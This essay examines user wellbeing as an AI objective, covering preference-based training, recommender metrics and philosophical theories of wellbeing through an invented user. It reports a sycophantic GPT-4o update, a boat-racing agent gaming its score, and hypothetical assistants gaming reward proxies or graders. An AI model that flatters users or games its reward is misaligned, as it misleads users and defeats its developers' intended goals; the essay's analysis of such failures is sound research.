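# User Wellbeing as an AI System's Objective: Definition, Personalised Benefit and Manipulation

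## What it means to make user wellbeing an AI system's objective

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and a benefit is a gain in wellbeing. Philosophers have argued about the concept since antiquity, and psychologists and economists have tried for decades to measure it. Recently it has become a question for engineers too. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use AI systems each month at more than a billion, and people now ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with relationships and hard decisions as well as spreadsheets.

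An AI system's objective is the quantity or standard that its developers train or direct it to achieve. For assistants, the objective has mostly been to give responses that people approve of. Many researchers, and now several AI companies, say that assistants should serve users' long-term benefit. OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the rules it writes for its models, that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether an artificial agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person. An assistant can always ask users what they meant, but to pursue their good it needs some account of what that good is.

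### What is good for a person

In an invented case, Dana is a 34-year-old nurse who wants to paint. Every night she asks an AI assistant whether she should leave her secure job to do it. When the assistant reassures her, she feels better, and the next night she asks again.

Dana's salary is good for her only because it pays for things like rent and canvas. Philosophers call this kind of value instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses "well-being" to mean what is non-instrumentally good for a person, which covers the things, such as pleasure or friendship, that make a life valuable to the person living it. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers, applies the same distinction to societies, where GDP growth matters only so far as it improves people's lives.

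What is good for Dana may also differ from what is morally good. If her ward is short of nurses, staying might be morally better because patients need her, but it might still make her own life worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gift to charity, which can be morally good even if we don't know whether giving was good for the giver. An assistant that aimed only to improve Dana's wellbeing would consider her patients only to the extent that what happened to them affected her, so user wellbeing can hardly be the sole standard for a system that also affects other people.

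We can ask how well Dana is doing this evening or how well her life goes as a whole. A reassuring answer probably raises her wellbeing tonight, but a year of such evenings may not make her life better. Some philosophers also hold that the order of events matters, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total wellbeing. A good life can also include feeling bad. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a woman in labour and an athlete who trains to exhaustion.

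### How training on approval works

Developers can't write Dana's wellbeing directly into a training program, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The usual proxy is people's judgement of which of several responses is better. Training on these judgements is called preference-based training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the standard version, the model writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a score r. They choose the scores so that the probability of a person preferring A to B comes out as

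P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring one more likely to be chosen. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some variants skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

The formula doesn't account for later effects on the user, because each score depends only on a prompt, a response and someone's immediate judgement. This matters little when someone asks for working code or a clear explanation, since they can see fairly quickly whether the answer succeeded, and Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for such work. It matters more for personal advice. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A comforting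 reply is harmless on any one evening, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and an evaluation that scores each reply separately won't penalise them for this.

Dana's nightly question has the same structure. She may have thought the matter through and lack only the nerve to act, in which case reassurance would help her, or she may be using the conversation to avoid a decision. She would give the reassuring answer a thumbs-up in both cases, so developers who see only the thumbs-up cannot know which case they are training on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes more generally that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (fitted to what a person has learned to expect), and that someone may click a link without gaining anything from it.

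Rewarding the assistant for long-term outcomes is difficult. A year of Dana's life includes hundreds of conversations along with everything else that happens to her, so a good or bad year is very weak evidence about which reply to reward. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Outcomes arrive late and are noisy, while approval arrives at every turn of a conversation, and Anderson and colleagues argue that training drifts towards whichever signal is plentiful. Commercial pressure adds to this drift, since companies that charge by use or set retention targets gain from conversations that continue.

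OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with and praising users without warrant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it within days.

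This is one company's account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The failure of the checks seems to me more instructive. The trial that should have caught the problem also measured whether users liked the model, so it had the same flaw as the ratings. Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sensibly treats preferences as evidence about people's values and rejects them as the target itself.

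### The precedent of recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, have already faced much of this problem. Many early systems ranked items by how likely the user was to click on them, which rewarded sensational headlines over worthwhile content. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies including Yahoo and Facebook then began to use "dwell time", the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. Later, most large platforms trained classifiers on examples of clickbait labelled by people, and these classifiers worked better than the hand-made metrics.

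Each change of metric addressed the last complaint but could cause another. Optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks, for instance, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its systems to account for "meaningful social interactions", which it intended as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. When Stray and colleagues wrote three years later, no one at the company had published any information on the outcome.

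Platforms then turned to "long-term value", which in practice mostly measures whether users keep coming back, not how their lives go. The measure covers a longer period but still tracks what is good for the platform, and a person who cannot stop scrolling scores well on it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimising for retention often fails to address addiction or weakened relationships, and can make them worse.

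A different idea from the same period was to ask people afterwards. Many people say in retrospect that they watch more television than they should, so a platform could show users a summary of their past month and ask how well it matched their goals. Designers have called a version of this "the regret test". It at least lets users judge their own lives, though Dana could also be mistaken when she answers next month.

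### The case for longer horizons

Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, apply this lesson to assistants. They use the term "alignment myopia" for a focus on immediate preferences that gives too little attention to later consequences. (Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human goals or values.) They sort the consequences into four facets of wellbeing, and for each, they compare what a user gains immediately with what may go wrong with long use.

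| Facet | Gain at the time | Risk over time |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help with ideas | Weaker recall and critical thinking, poorer learning of skills |
| Social health | Companionship, practice for difficult conversations | Lost social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective wellbeing | Comfort at any hour, relief from low moods | Emotional dependency, less resilience |
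| Identity and agency | Room to explore who one is, confidence | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose in work |

Dana's evenings fall mainly under the last two rows. She gets relief each night, and she may be losing the habit of trusting her own view of her life.

The evidence behind the table is uneven. A year-long study of cancer specialists found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Other research found benefits, such as reduced loneliness among users of AI companions who already had a moderate social circle. Many of the wider social effects are possibilities suggested by researchers whom Denton and colleagues cite. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training methods are not the only cause of these risks, and that long-run effects are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour because so much else affects people's lives. Their paper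 makes a good case that today's training signals would miss any slow harm, but it provides much less evidence of how much is occurring.

The proposed remedy is to collect signals over conversations, days, months and years, and to balance immediate against later value without replacing preferences with a single fixed conception of welfare. This is reasonable, but collecting signals for longer does not settle which outcomes count as benefits. If Dana leaves the hospital and ends up poorer, more anxious and prouder of how she spends her days, someone still has to decide whether she benefited.

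### When a definition is good enough

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes long-term wellbeing as a major open problem and divides it into three tasks, which are defining wellbeing for the context, measuring it in a working product, and optimising for outcomes months or years away. These tasks suggest three tests for a definition of wellbeing used as an objective, and a fourth follows from the fact that the life in question is the user's own.

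- Ranking: the definition ranks outcomes, so that of two ways Dana's life might go it implies which is better for her.
- Evidence: someone can estimate its terms from evidence that a developer or a system could actually obtain.
- Optimisation: it still picks out good outcomes after a capable system has worked hard to score well on it.
- Acceptance: the user could accept it as a standard for her own life.

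The four facets above do not pass the ranking test by themselves, because they do not specify how much calm Dana should give up for a stronger sense of purpose, and were not meant to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that anyone will find a theory to settle such trade-offs, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people weigh them all the time, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. Both points seem partly right. People can make these comparisons case by case, but that falls well short of a rule that a developer could write down in advance.

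More ambitious definitions of wellbeing have trouble meeting the evidence test. "Dana flourishes" may be the right objective, but until someone specifies what would count as evidence of it, neither Dana nor the developer can tell whether the assistant is helping.

Definitions that look practical fail worst when a system optimises for them. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He warns that a proxy may be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum. Suppose a developer sensibly decides that asking the same question every night is a bad sign, and rewards the assistant when Dana asks less often. The assistant would achieve that within a week by giving cold, unhelpful answers.

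The acceptance test applies to the standard, so Dana may still dislike particular answers. She might resent being asked how much she has saved to cover a year without wages, yet agree that an adviser should ask. She could also enjoy every conversation but be appalled to learn that the system was trying to keep her in a good mood. Laukkonen and colleagues go further and want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues on their behalf.

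An objective can pass some of these tests while failing others. Dana's rating of her mood at bedtime, on a scale of one to ten, is easy to collect and makes it simple to rank her evenings. But an AI system that tried to maximise that rating would have to reassure her endlessly, and she would have good reason to reject that objective.

### A quantity to maximise or a consideration to weigh

How strictly a definition of wellbeing must meet the tests depends on how it is used. A reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so if wellbeing supplies the reward, the agent can exploit any error in the definition. Gabriel discusses a gentler alternative, satisficing, which aims for people to have enough of certain goods. A related proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would make an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes, so that it has less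 reason to seek the highest score.

An AI system can also treat user wellbeing as one of several considerations that guide its behaviour. Anthropic takes this approach with its model, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and conduct Anthropic intends for Claude in *Claude's Constitution*. They ask Claude to attend to what users want right now, their deeper goals, their unstated standards and their right to decide matters within their own lives, and to give "appropriate weight" to their wellbeing. They accept reliance on Claude where the user would endorse it on reflection. An assistant of this kind might answer Dana's question, mention that she has asked it every night this month, and leave the decision to her.

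OpenAI similarly treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be a technical target, but they warn against systems that treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

Weighing a user's wellbeing requires a less exact definition than optimising for it. An assistant can notice that Dana seems stuck, much as a friend can, without a complete ranking of the lives open to her. But "appropriate weight" is vague and specifies no amount, so an outsider would struggle to show that Claude had given too little. The approach also doesn't avoid optimisation entirely. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and if any developer trains a model on scores for how much care its responses show, those scores become a proxy like any other. The model might learn to end each night's answer by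 suggesting that Dana talk to a friend because graders favour that suggestion, whether or not it helps her.

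## The rival theories of wellbeing and what each would tell an AI to do

Whether a talk with a friend would help Dana depends on what it means for something to be good for her. Most philosophers sort the possible answers as Parfit (1984) did in "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", a short appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think the best life for a person is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. At the end of the appendix, Parfit sketches a combination of these views that philosophers now call a hybrid theory.

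Theorists can agree about what is good for people but disagree about why, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two questions. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both say that Dana's pleasure in painting is good for her, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because she wants it. An assistant can act on either explanation as long as what pleases Dana is also what she wants, but it would have to choose between the explanations if it could give her the pleasure without the painting.

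### Hedonism

According to hedonism, a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, states the view in terms of experience: a person's life is going well when he finds it, or its main ingredients, agreeable or satisfying. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. So if h(t) is how pleasant Dana's experience is at time t, with negative values for pain, her lifetime wellbeing is the area under the curve:

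W = ∫ h(t) dt.

This objective is simple, but it is not obvious what h measures. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving an intellectual problem have no distinctive feeling in common. He suggests that an experience is a pleasure if the person wants it while having it, and calls this theory preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be euphoric and confused. According to preference-hedonism, thinking clearly in torment was better for him. Dana, who is swearing at a canvas at midnight but doesn't want to stop, may likewise be having a better evening than a mood tracker would show.

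The main argument for hedonism is that nothing seems able to benefit or harm you unless it affects your experience. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, calls this the experience requirement. He defends it by arguing that if fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could also benefit her after she died. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate, so fame that never affects a person's experience does her no good.

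Parfit agrees that death makes no difference here, but thinks desire theorists should draw the opposite conclusion. If a father wanted above all to be a good parent, and his mistakes ruin his children's lives after he dies, Parfit thinks a desire theorist should say that the father's own life went worse. Bramble concedes that his own example is not decisive, since posthumous benefits might exist but be small. The experience requirement also does not imply hedonism, because some philosophers think that conscious states can be good for reasons other than their pleasantness.

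The best-known counterexample comes from Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives you any experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware that you are there. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it. If so, something besides experience matters to us.

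Experiments have weakened this argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused to plug in. But about a third of those who refused seem to have ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in the machine, only 13% chose to leave for reality. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half of her life in the machine, and 55% thought she should choose the machine. People seem to be biased towards whichever life they already have, and that bias isn't evidence about what wellbeing is.

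A later study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something closer to what an AI assistant might do. They replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how a person feels but not what she perceives, and the share of people who would accept the offer rose from 29% to 53%. This suggests that people may object less to artificial feelings than to losing contact with the world.

Nozick has another example that doesn't involve the tank. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. In fact the critics and his friends only pretend to admire his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him, and he never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our own children. A preference for the status quo cannot explain this reaction, because we can compare his life with an otherwise identical one in which the admiration and love are real. Hedonists can reply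 that moral disapproval of the deceivers affects our judgement. They can also say that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, so it is useful for us to believe that reality matters. This second reply works only while pursuing pleasure directly is a poor way of getting it, so the belief would stop being useful if a system could supply pleasure reliably.

A hedonist would have the assistant compare Dana's possible futures by how they would feel to her. On this view, reassurance is good for her while it comforts her but bad for her if it leads to years of regret. False praise for a mediocre painting does her no harm if she enjoys the praise and never learns the truth. A hedonist developer could still forbid flattery, but the reason would be that people often find out the truth.

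### Desire theories

On a desire theory, Dana's life goes well to the extent that what she wants actually happens, even if she doesn't feel fulfilled or know that it happened. Someone in Nozick's machine who wants to write a novel never writes one, so a desire theorist can explain what is wrong with the machine.

The theory became popular partly through economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, but economists can observe people's choices and infer a ranking of what they want. Preference-based training relies on choices for the same reason. A better argument for the theory is that it takes its standard from the person herself. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own. Desire theories therefore initially do well on the acceptance test from the previous section,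 because Dana can hardly complain that her own wants are someone else's standard.

Parfit objects to the view that every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. On this view, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls the case "the stranger on the train" because an earlier chapter of Parfit's book sets the meeting there.

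Parfit repairs desire theory by counting only desires about one's own life, a restriction he calls the Success Theory. Suppose an exile can no longer contact his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, his life does not go worse on this theory, though he wanted the child to live. If the children fail because of how he brought them up, his life does go worse, because he wanted to succeed as a parent. Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. A devoted fan's wish for her team to win is not about her own life, yet the victory seems good for her. He thinks nobody has yet found a generally accepted solution. An assistant would have the same difficulty with Dana's wish that a former patient has recovered. The wish is hardly about her own life, but it may matter to her more than most things that are.

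There is also the question of how to add desires up. The simplest method, which Parfit calls summative, gives each desire a number for its strength, counts it as positive if fulfilled and negative if not, and takes the total:

W = Σ sᵢfᵢ, where sᵢ is the strength of desire i, and fᵢ is +1 if the desire is fulfilled and −1 if it is not.

In his counterexample, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You'll then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once because you have plenty. The dose gives you no pleasure, and you would rather not be an addict. But the summative method implies that the injection makes your life better, because the thousands of morning desires you'll fulfil outweigh that wish.

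Dana's case can produce the same result. If her desire for reassurance each night has a strength of 2, a year of reassuring answers adds 730 to her total. If her wish to settle the question has a strength of 500, leaving it unfulfilled subtracts 500, so she still has a net gain of 230.

Parfit proposes counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He rejects the simpler rule of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire that the agony stop, and her pain surely counts. On his view, addiction is bad for you because you don't want to be an addict. An assistant could apply this to Dana by asking her, on some calmer afternoon, what she thinks of having the same conversation every night.

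Heathwood defends the summative method. He argues that if you want the injection while you are having it, it must be pleasant on Parfit's own account of pleasure. The habit then looks more like enjoying a coffee every morning than like addiction, and your wish to be free of it resembles the guilt of someone whose strict upbringing taught her to distrust innocent pleasures. This is a reasonable answer for a drug that changes nothing else in your life. It is less convincing for Dana, whose nightly comfort may be taking the place of a decision she wants to make. A defender of the summative method would have to say that she is still better off.

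Global preferences also have a weakness, because people can form them in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery because he has no idea what such a life would be like, though he might well have been better off leaving.

### Idealised preferences

The natural response is to ask what the monk would want if he knew more. An idealised preference is what a person would want for themselves if they were fully informed and reasoning well. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this idea in the nineteenth century, and two later philosophers developed its standard forms.

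Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at suitable times, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. If Dana pictures the unpaid bills and the empty studio often enough and still wants to paint, her desire counts as rational.

Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), treated the informed self as an adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the formula: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. This solves the problem that a fully informed self may not need what the actual person needs. An all-knowing Dana would not want to read a guide to how painters pay tax, since she would already know everything in it, but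 she would want the actual Dana to read it.

Idealising seems to repair desire theories while keeping what made them attractive. It corrects wants that rest on mistakes, but the standard still comes from the person herself. It also avoids appealing directly to facts about value, because the informed self learns only ordinary facts, such as what galleries pay and how lonely the work is. This is a considerable advantage for someone building an AI system, because predicting what Dana would want if she knew more looks like a hard but familiar problem, unlike deciding what she ought to want.

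The word "informed" is a problem because, as David Velleman argued against Brandt in 1988, the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how she represents them. Dana might want different things after reading a table of artists' incomes than after watching a film about one painter who went broke, even if both were accurate. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help, because there are many vivid presentations and their order may matter too. An AI system informing Dana would have to choose among them, and its choice could influence what she ends up wanting.

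Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. His main objection is that a person can know some lives only by living them. To compare 20 years of nursing with 20 years of painting, an informed Dana would need to know both from the inside. If she lives them one after the other, the first changes how the second feels. A painter who remembers earning a steady wage experiences poverty differently from someone who has never had one. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is hard to say what she would want with dozens of incompatible lives in her memory, or whether she would be sane. Sobel also worried that such a superior being might see our limited lives as we see severe brain damage, and conclude that we'd be better off dead.

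Even if such a person existed, it is unclear why Dana should listen to her, a problem Connie Rosati raised in a 1995 paper. According to a review by Norlin (1995), one of Rosati's starting points is that what is good for you must connect with what you care about. Becoming fully informed might change what Dana cares about so much that her informed self's advice would have no more authority for her than a well-read stranger's. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) responds to Rosati's related argument that the account ties a person to her current motives and so cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to become. It counts a person's ideals among her motives. This helps if Dana already has an ideal of herself as an artist, but much less if she is trying to decide whether to have one.

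Shemmer adds that the informed self can't reasonably want Dana to want something it would be irrational for her to want, and that she needs some rational way of acquiring the desire. The informed self's recommendations are therefore limited partly by what it could reliably convey to her. An AI adviser may predict that Dana would love printmaking, but if it can't give her good reason to believe this, she would be taking up printmaking on trust.

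John Rawls's grass counter raises a different problem, because we can grant that the man is fully informed. Rawls imagined a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for him. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics and still prefers to count. Many people cannot believe this is the best life for him, but others think it is, provided he really understands the alternatives and has no neurosis.

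Parfit thinks it is inadequate to dismiss the case as too strange to matter, because admitting that an informed person could want what is bad for him already means giving up the theory. Sidgwick did give it up, and concluded that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This assumes that some things are worth desiring and others are not.

These objections undermine the idea of a final, complete set of informed wishes that a system could discover and then maximise. They don't show that information is useless, because correcting one false belief at a time doesn't require a self who knows everything. If Dana wrongly thinks she would lose her nursing registration by taking a year off, the assistant can correct her and see whether her wishes change.

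### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something close to that in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that because nobody could safely write down human values in advance, a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It should then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

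He illustrates the basic step with a man who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so anyone who wanted to help would give him box B. This extrapolation is short, since it corrects one belief and the man would thank the helper at once. The full proposal involves extrapolating changes in knowledge, character and shared history for everyone alive.

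The philosophers' objections apply with more force at that scale. Velleman's complaint applies because "knew more" leaves open which facts people learn first and in what form. Sobel doubted that one person could take in many lives, and the same doubt now extends to billions of people. Rosati could ask why present people should accept the wishes of descendants who resemble them so little. The extrapolated wishes are also supposed to be "coherent", but they might conflict however long people had grown up together.

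Yudkowsky anticipated some of these objections. He proposed that an AI should be less willing to act on a person's extrapolated wish the more unpredictable it is (*spread*), the more it contradicts itself (*muddle*), and the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now (*distance*). This is a sensible answer to the objection that no single informed self exists, because the system holds back where the possible selves disagree. It is only a partial answer to the objection about authority. Every informed version of Dana might agree that she should give up painting and enter a convent, and the actual Dana could still reasonably refuse. A limit on distance would help, much as Shemmer's point about what an adviser can convey does, but someone would have to decide how much distance is too much.

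Applied to a single user such as Dana, the idea is that an assistant should act on its estimate of what she would want if she were fully informed. That estimate is hard to put to the evidence test. If a system predicts that Dana will like a book, she can read it and report back. But she will never be fully informed, so she can't confirm what she would want if she were.

### Wants shrunk by deprivation

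Adaptive preferences are preferences that people have fitted to what they can get. They may seem poor evidence of what is good for a person, even when that person is well informed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. A theory that counts fulfilled desires would rate such lives too highly, because people who want little are easy to satisfy. Hedonism would make much the same mistake where people have also learned to be cheerful.

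Defenders of idealised preferences can say that these women lacked information, and Nussbaum's account supports them to some extent, since learning about other ways of living did change what the women wanted. But information may not be enough for someone who has been taught that good things are not for people like her. She can know that other women own land and go to school and still not want either for herself. In his own theory, Sumner tries to deal with this by identifying wellbeing with authentic happiness, the happiness of a person who is informed and whose values are her own, not the product of manipulation or an oppressive upbringing.

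The difficulty is that everybody's wants adapt. A dancer who turns to teaching at 40 has adjusted her wishes to what her knees can still do, and this looks like wisdom. To distinguish her from the women in Nussbaum's example, we seem to need some view about which losses matter or which kinds of upbringing leave a person's judgement intact. Suppose Dana says that painting on Sundays is enough for her. She may have found a good balance, or she may have heard throughout her childhood that art was for richer families. She is equally content in both cases, so an assistant that learned only from her contentment could not tell them apart.

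### Objective lists

Objective-list theorists avoid the problem by denying that people's desires determine what is good for them. On Parfit's sample list, the good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and the bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. On this view, malnutrition and ignorance are bad even for people who have stopped minding them, and the grass counter is wasting a talent.

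James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) has a similar list, including accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She means them as a minimum that governments owe citizens, not a full theory of wellbeing. She wants governments to provide the opportunity and leave its use to the person, so someone with enough food may still choose to fast.

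The best argument for these theories is that we want some things because we think they are worthwhile, rather than thinking them worthwhile because we want them. Dana, for example, wants to paint well because she thinks painting well is worth doing. Nozick makes the same point about his machine, arguing that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that this is why we desire it. Desire theorists can reply that some wants, such as a taste for pistachio ice cream, have no deeper reason behind them. That seems right about ice cream but less plausible about friendship or a career.

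Objective list theories have the most trouble with a person who has everything on the list, such as knowledge, accomplishment and love, but takes no pleasure in any of it and would not mind losing it. It is hard to believe that her life is going very well for her. Critics also call these theories elitist because they imply that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies to the charge of elitism. The first is that autonomy, meaning the informed and reflective running of one's own life, can itself be on the list. The second is that even a very demanding theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on them. Both replies are sound, but the second is less reassuring when the theory is an AI system's objective. A philosopher can believe that Dana should develop her talent and still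 leave her alone, but a system scored on how far she develops it has an incentive to push her, unless its developers add a separate rule against pushing.

List theorists must also explain why some goods belong on the list and others don't. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) argues that if the items share a feature that makes them good, that feature could replace the list, and if they share none, it is unclear why these items are there and others are not. Perfectionists answer that the items all develop human nature. Other list theorists rely on careful reflection about cases, and can fairly say that hedonists do the same but end up with one item. A list without weights also fails the ranking test, as the four facets did. Dana's hospital job gives her useful work and colleagues, while painting would develop an ability she has neglected, and most lists count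 both as good for her. The theory does firmly imply that it would be bad for Dana if the assistant deceived her about her work, even if she enjoyed the praise and never found out.

### Hybrid theories

Parfit noticed that hedonists and list theorists often argue in the same way. The hedonist imagines knowledge or love without any enjoyment, finds it worthless, and concludes that only the enjoyment was valuable. This argument assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps a good life consists in both having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them, and either is worth little without the other.

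In symbols, if G stands for how worthwhile an activity is and E for how much the person wants or enjoys it, the hybrid theory is closer to

W = G × E than to W = G + E.

Parfit gives no formula, and multiplication is only the simplest way to show the idea. Multiplying gives a low score to the accomplished woman who is unmoved by anything, because her E is near zero, and to the man whose friends and family deceive him, because his G is low. The theory also keeps some of the appeal of desire theories, since nothing can benefit Dana much if it leaves her indifferent.

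Simple comforts are awkward for hybrid theories. A dying patient who gets relief from pain has surely benefited, even if she does nothing worthwhile with the time. A hybrid theorist can treat pain separately, or count the absence of suffering as a worthwhile thing, though this makes the theory less neat. Bramble has a more basic objection. Suppose a person has both pleasure and real fame, then loses the fame without learning of it. On a hybrid theory she is worse off, though nothing in her experience has changed. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement must therefore reject hybrids along with objective lists. Heathwood, who defends desire theories, finds hybrids promising but doubts that they fully capture the thought that a person's good must appeal to her.

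A hybrid objective has a practical advantage over either of its halves. An assistant can't score well by flattering Dana, which raises E but not G, or by nagging her into an evening class that she hates. It has to find something worth doing that she also wants to do. The advantage shrinks once developers replace G and E with things they can measure, because a capable system can exploit two proxies as well as one. Developers would also need the list and its weights, as any list theorist does.

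### Whether the theories agree in practice

A developer might reasonably decide not to choose among these theories. The essay in The Gradient takes this position about AI, arguing that nobody has a settled theory of wellbeing and that people have flourished without one. There is wide agreement that close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotions make lives go well, and AI researchers can use existing measures of these while remembering that they are imperfect. The Happier Lives Institute similarly observes that a happy, successful, wise and loved person is doing well on every plausible theory.

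The table applies the theories to three situations that Dana's assistant might face. The last is the least realistic at present.

| Theory | Worry has stopped her sleeping | Reassurance keeps her content but undecided | The assistant could make her stop caring about painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Help her sleep | Continue, if this gives her the most pleasure over her life | Do it, if she would be happier |
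| Desire theory, summative | Help her sleep | Continue, if the nightly wishes outweigh the wish to decide | Do it, if she would then get more of what she wants |
| Idealised preferences | Help her sleep | Stop, if an informed Dana would want her to face the question | Do it only if an informed Dana would want the change |
| Objective list | Help her sleep | Stop, if it costs her independence or the use of her talent | Don't, unless she gains more of the other goods |
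| Hybrid | Help her sleep | Stop, if the comfort replaces something worthwhile that she wants | Don't, unless she comes to love something at least as worthwhile |

The first column gives the pragmatic claim its strongest support. Losing sleep makes Dana miserable, frustrates most of her plans and damages her health, so every theorist has a reason to want it to stop. The same is true of many ordinary harms, including fraud, untreated illness and isolation. A developer who wants an assistant to avoid encouraging these harms does not need to decide which theory of wellbeing is correct.

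The theories agree more about what is good for people than about how good it is. The Happier Lives Institute compares two common measures of wellbeing. How people feel from moment to moment corresponds roughly to hedonism, and how satisfied they are with their lives corresponds roughly to a global desire theory. Mostly the same things improve both, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than day-to-day happiness. Dana's choice involves a large pay cut, so an assistant that relied on life satisfaction might advise more caution than one that relied on mood.

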